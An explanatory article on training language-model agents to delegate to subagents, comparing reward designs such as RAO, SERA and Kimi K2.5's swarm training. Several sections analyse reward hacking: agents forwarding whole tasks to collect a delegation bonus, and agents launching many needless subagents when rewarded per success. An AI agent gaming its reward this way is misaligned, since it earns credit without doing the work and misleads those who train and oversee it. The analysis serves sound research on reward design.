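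Each agent, from the root to the leaves, gets its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its children that succeed)

Success runs from 0 to 1. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the delegation bonus, and an agent with no children gets no bonus. Gandhi and colleagues use the share of children that succeed, not the number that succeed, so that an agent can't raise its reward just by creating more children.

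The model attempts each task eight times, which produces eight trees. If an agent's reward is higher than the average root reward in the other seven trees, training makes that agent's choices more likely. Because subagents can greatly outnumber roots, the researchers also give every level of the tree equal total weight.

In a shorter test on crafting tasks, the full method had a success rate of 89 percent. The rate fell to 79 percent when subagents received the root's reward instead of their own, and to 75 percent without the equal weighting.

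### What the trained agents could do

Gandhi and colleagues tested RAO on three benchmarks. TextCraft-Synth is a text game in which agents craft items from invented recipes. In Oolong-Real, agents answer questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and in DeepDive they answer questions that require a series of web searches. The baseline on each benchmark was the same model, trained with reinforcement learning to work alone.

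| | TextCraft-Synth | Oolong-Real | DeepDive |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Depth limit in training | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Score, single agent | 73% | 0.203 | 24% |
| Score, agents that delegate | 96% | 0.320 | 40% |
| Seconds per task, single agent | 35.7 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| Seconds per task, agents that delegate | 19.8 | 175.4 | 233.0 |

The times cover only tasks on which both methods succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, scored above zero. DeepDive's test had only 50 questions, so its 16-point gap could be partly due to chance.

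The crafting results are the strongest. The researchers trained only on medium tasks, whose recipes are four to six levels deep, then tested on hard ones with seven to nine levels. Agents that could delegate solved 88 percent of the hard tasks, compared with 20 percent for the single agent. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, the single agent solved only 48 percent of them at least once.

The depth limit was 6 in training and 12 in testing, and the agents used up to ten levels. On successful runs, the depth of the tree roughly followed the depth of the recipe, which suggests the model had learned to match its delegation to the task. But the prompt also "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients, so training wasn't the only influence on how the agents delegated.

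Delegation saved time only when subagents could work in parallel. In the crafting game, agents started 83.9 percent of their subagents in parallel and finished hard tasks 2.5 times as fast as the single agent, despite taking 2.8 times as many steps. On DeepDive, where each search usually depends on the previous one, only 1.6 percent of delegations were parallel, and the team took almost 18 times as long.

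On an easier benchmark, where the task was to find a single relevant email, the delegating agents learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent. Training an agent to delegate therefore seems most worthwhile for jobs that are long or hard to do in one context.

Another group, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), later reran RAO on TextCraft-Synth with a depth limit of 3 in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. RAO's average success rate was 68.9 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for the better of two single agents trained with reinforcement learning. The ability to delegate raised an untrained model's success rate only from 23.1 to 26.4 percent, so most of the benefit came from training. RAO solved only 3.4 percent of the tasks in a new "extreme" category.

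### Does the bonus reward passing the whole task on?

When λ is 0.4, an agent that receives the pickaxe order earns 1.0 if it makes the pickaxe itself. If it gives the whole order to a child that makes the pickaxe, the agent can report success and collect the full bonus, for a total of 1.4.

| What happens | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the task itself | 1.0 | 1.0 |
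| It splits the task between two children, and everyone succeeds | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| It passes the whole task to one child, which succeeds | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Its child completes a small errand, but the agent fails | 0 | 0.4 |
| Every agent passes the task on and nobody executes it | 0 | 0 |

By itself, the formula rewards pure forwarding as long as some agent eventually does the work. If three agents in a chain forward the order and a fourth makes the pickaxe, the first three each receive a reward of 1.4 and the fourth receives 1.0.

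Forwarding can increase an agent's average reward even if it makes failure more likely. Suppose λ = 0.4 and an agent working alone would succeed 70 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.70. If a child given the whole task would succeed only 55 percent of the time, forwarding would earn an average of 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77. Forwarding earns more than working alone as long as the child's success rate is above 50 percent.

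A depth limit can stop a delegation loop during training without teaching agents to avoid forwarding. The limit leaves the last agent unable to delegate, and if that agent does the job, every agent above it gets the bonus. An endless chain would earn nothing, so training should discourage it. Limits on steps don't help much, because each new agent gets its own allowance and a handoff takes very few steps.

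Setting λ to zero removes the incentive, and Gandhi and colleagues did this on two of their three benchmarks. They recommend the bonus only for models that delegate too little at the start of training. But at λ = 0, forwarding and executing both earn 1.0 if the task succeeds, so the reward doesn't discourage forwarding.

The paper's main text doesn't discuss agents that forward their whole task, but an appendix addresses this. On DeepDive, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each subagent had succeeded. The judge is instructed to fail a subagent that repeatedly forwards "nearly the same or whole goal" without useful work, even if the final answer is correct, and to give no credit for merely rewording the goal.

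With this judge, a forwarding subagent would earn 0 instead of 1.0. It would earn only 0.4 even if λ were 0.4, so doing the work would be the better choice. The rule resembles ReDel's check for identical instructions, but it applies to the task's meaning and acts through training. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how often the judge failed an agent for this reason.

Oolong-Real was the only one of the three main benchmarks with a delegation bonus. Its judge's instructions allow subagents and contain no rule about forwarding. The agents' prompt prohibits subagents for texts of 32,000 characters or fewer, but the judge's instructions don't include this restriction.

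The task probably discouraged forwarding. The transcripts contained at least 55,000 tokens, while an agent in training could hold only 32,000, so a child that received the whole transcript would have had the same difficulty reading it as its parent. In testing, nearly all successful runs had just one level of subagents. Successful runs averaged 61.5 steps, but at the stated limit of 15 steps per agent, a root with one child could take at most 30. This suggests that roots usually divided the transcript among several children, as the researchers intended.

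Gandhi and colleagues found a different way that agents can exploit a bonus. In an experiment on crafting tasks, they rewarded the number of successful subagents instead of the share that succeeded. At λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeded with ten successful subagents would earn 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5. The agents began launching many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and the success rate dropped sharply after 40 training steps. Rewarding the share kept training stable, but an agent can still earn the full bonus by giving the whole task to one subagent, if that subagent succeeds.

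### A newer reward with the same weakness

Lyu and colleagues tried to reward good division of work more directly. In their method, SERA, a delegating agent first lists criteria for judging the child's work. The model later uses those criteria to score the child, and part of its training teaches it to write criteria that successful attempts meet better than failed ones.

SERA also rewards each act of delegation according to how much of the tree it is responsible for:

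delegation reward = root's success × (leaves below this delegation ÷ all leaves in the tree)

If a root divides the work of building a house among four leaves and the team succeeds, each delegation earns 0.25. If the root instead gives the whole job to one child, which builds the house alone, that delegation earns 1 because the tree has only one leaf. If that child passes the whole job to its own child, both delegations earn 1.

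Lyu and colleagues expect trivial handoffs to score near zero. This is right for a small subtask in a large tree, but the formula gives the highest possible score to a handoff of the whole task. The list of criteria might not reveal the problem either, because a parent that forwards a whole task can still write good criteria for it. The depth limit of 3 kept any chain of such handoffs short in their experiments.

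SERA nevertheless did better than RAO overall. It averaged 74.3 percent on TextCraft-Synth, compared with RAO's 68.9, and 65.1 percent on a set of coordination tasks, compared with 51.9. The delegation reward added 4.8 points on the coordination tasks but slightly lowered the TextCraft-Synth score. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether the agents forwarded less.

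### When training stops a root from delegating

A root can also learn to do everything itself, even though it could use subagents in parallel. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calls this "serial collapse".

Suppose a root succeeds half the time on its own and 30 percent of the time when it first tries delegating, but could reach 80 percent with practice at delegating. Early in training, working alone earns more reward, so the root does it more often. It then gets less practice at delegating and may never learn how to delegate well.

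Moonshot's solution was to pay the root temporarily for delegating. Its reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the final result

The reward for creating subagents encourages the root to try delegating before it is good at it. But a root can collect this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which the technical report calls "spurious parallelism". The reward for finished subtasks is meant to discourage this, though a root could still earn both rewards by assigning easy subtasks. Moonshot removed that incentive by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result was rewarded by the end of training.

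Moonshot trained only the root. The subagents were fixed copies from an earlier stage of training, so they couldn't learn from the root's rewards to forward their tasks. Keeping them fixed also made it easier to tell whether the root was improving.

The training also limited "critical steps", a measure of how long a job takes when subagents work in parallel. For each stage, the measure adds the root's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If a job needs 60 steps, a root working alone uses 60 critical steps. A root that spends one step dividing the job equally among three subagents uses 1 + 20 = 21. If it gives the whole job to one subagent, it uses 1 + 60 = 61. Forwarding the whole job is therefore slightly worse than doing it by this measure, but not under RAO's reward.

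During training, the model's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose together. Kimi's announcement of the model reports swarms of up to 100 subagents that finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Neither account reports how often roots trained without the temporary rewards fell back to working alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from those rewards.

Gandhi and colleagues saw a brief version of the same problem on Oolong-Real. Between about steps 40 and 80 of training, the root began filling its own context by printing the entire transcript into it. It then went back to dividing the text among subagents. RAO's bonus for successful children was active throughout, so a bonus doesn't always prevent the problem.

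### Learning from examples

Developers can also train a model to imitate good delegation, without designing a reward for it. For *SearchSwarm*, Lan and colleagues wrote detailed instructions on when to delegate and how to brief a subagent, had models answer research questions under those instructions, and trained a new model on the best runs.

Training examples must be selected carefully because a model may copy bad habits from them. Lan and colleagues kept a main agent's run only if the final answer was correct, and removed runs with repeated identical tool calls. Since delegation is a tool call in their system, this would exclude runs in which the root kept sending exactly the same order. In some runs they paired a strong main agent with a weaker subagent so that the examples would show the main agent checking unreliable results.

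Before this training, the base model never called a subagent, even with the detailed instructions. Afterwards, delegation made up more than 70 percent of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The agent's score rose from 43.4 to 68.1 percent.

Training on well-organised research apparently also made the model better at working alone, which accounts for part of the improvement. With delegation switched off, the trained model scored 52.0 percent on a sample of BrowseComp questions, and the base model scored 43.5 percent.

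More delegation did not mean better answers either. On BrowseComp, the main agent typically called subagents three to five times on questions it answered correctly, but it sometimes called them far more often on questions it got wrong. Harder questions may need more searches, though some of these runs could also involve repeated reassignment. Descending delegation was impossible because the subagents had no delegation tool.

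In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a model produce its own training examples. The model writes instructions for a team, runs the team, judges the result and revises the instructions. It then trains on its best runs with those instructions removed, so that it learns to organise the work without them. After two cycles, the model's score per token of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four research benchmarks.

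### Learning to change a failing order

None of these rewards directly trains a root to stop repeating an order that can't succeed. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In the standard arrangement it describes, the root can only delegate or finish, and it hears from a subagent only when that subagent stops. Feng and colleagues let a subagent pause, present evidence of a problem, and request a change to its task, tools, background information or budget. The root can then revise the order or end the attempt.

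A leaf with no wood could therefore pause and ask for logs before using up its steps. The request also helps train the root. The model first judges whether the root's original order caused the problem, since the cause may be something else, such as the user changing the task. If the order was the cause, the model turns the leaf's request into advice. Training then makes the root's choices more like those the same model would make if given that advice.

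Across three benchmarks, this training raised the success of small root models by an average of 10 percent relative to other training methods. The gain is promising, but we can't tell from it how many repeated orders the training prevented.

Less work has gone into training agents to stop. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, examined 84 works published up to early May 2026 and found no explicit method for training a team's decision to stop. In RAO, finishing is one of the actions an agent can choose, so training affects it indirectly through the final result. A root that stops because a pickaxe cannot be made receives the same zero reward as one that repeats the order until it runs out of steps.

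### The missing measurement

The change in how often Lan and colleagues' model called subagents is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of undercommitment, but it measures only how much the root delegated. It doesn't distinguish a run in which the root divided the work well from one in which it forwarded everything.

The error rates that Ding and colleagues reported measure judgement better, but they compare finished models, not the same model before and after training. They also couldn't show whether subagents forward their tasks, since only the main agent could delegate.

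The researchers could get the missing figure from RAO's experiments by counting how often agents hand off whole tasks at the start and end of training. Comparing these counts with λ at 0 and at 0.4 would also show whether agents learn to hand off whole tasks because of the bonus in practice.
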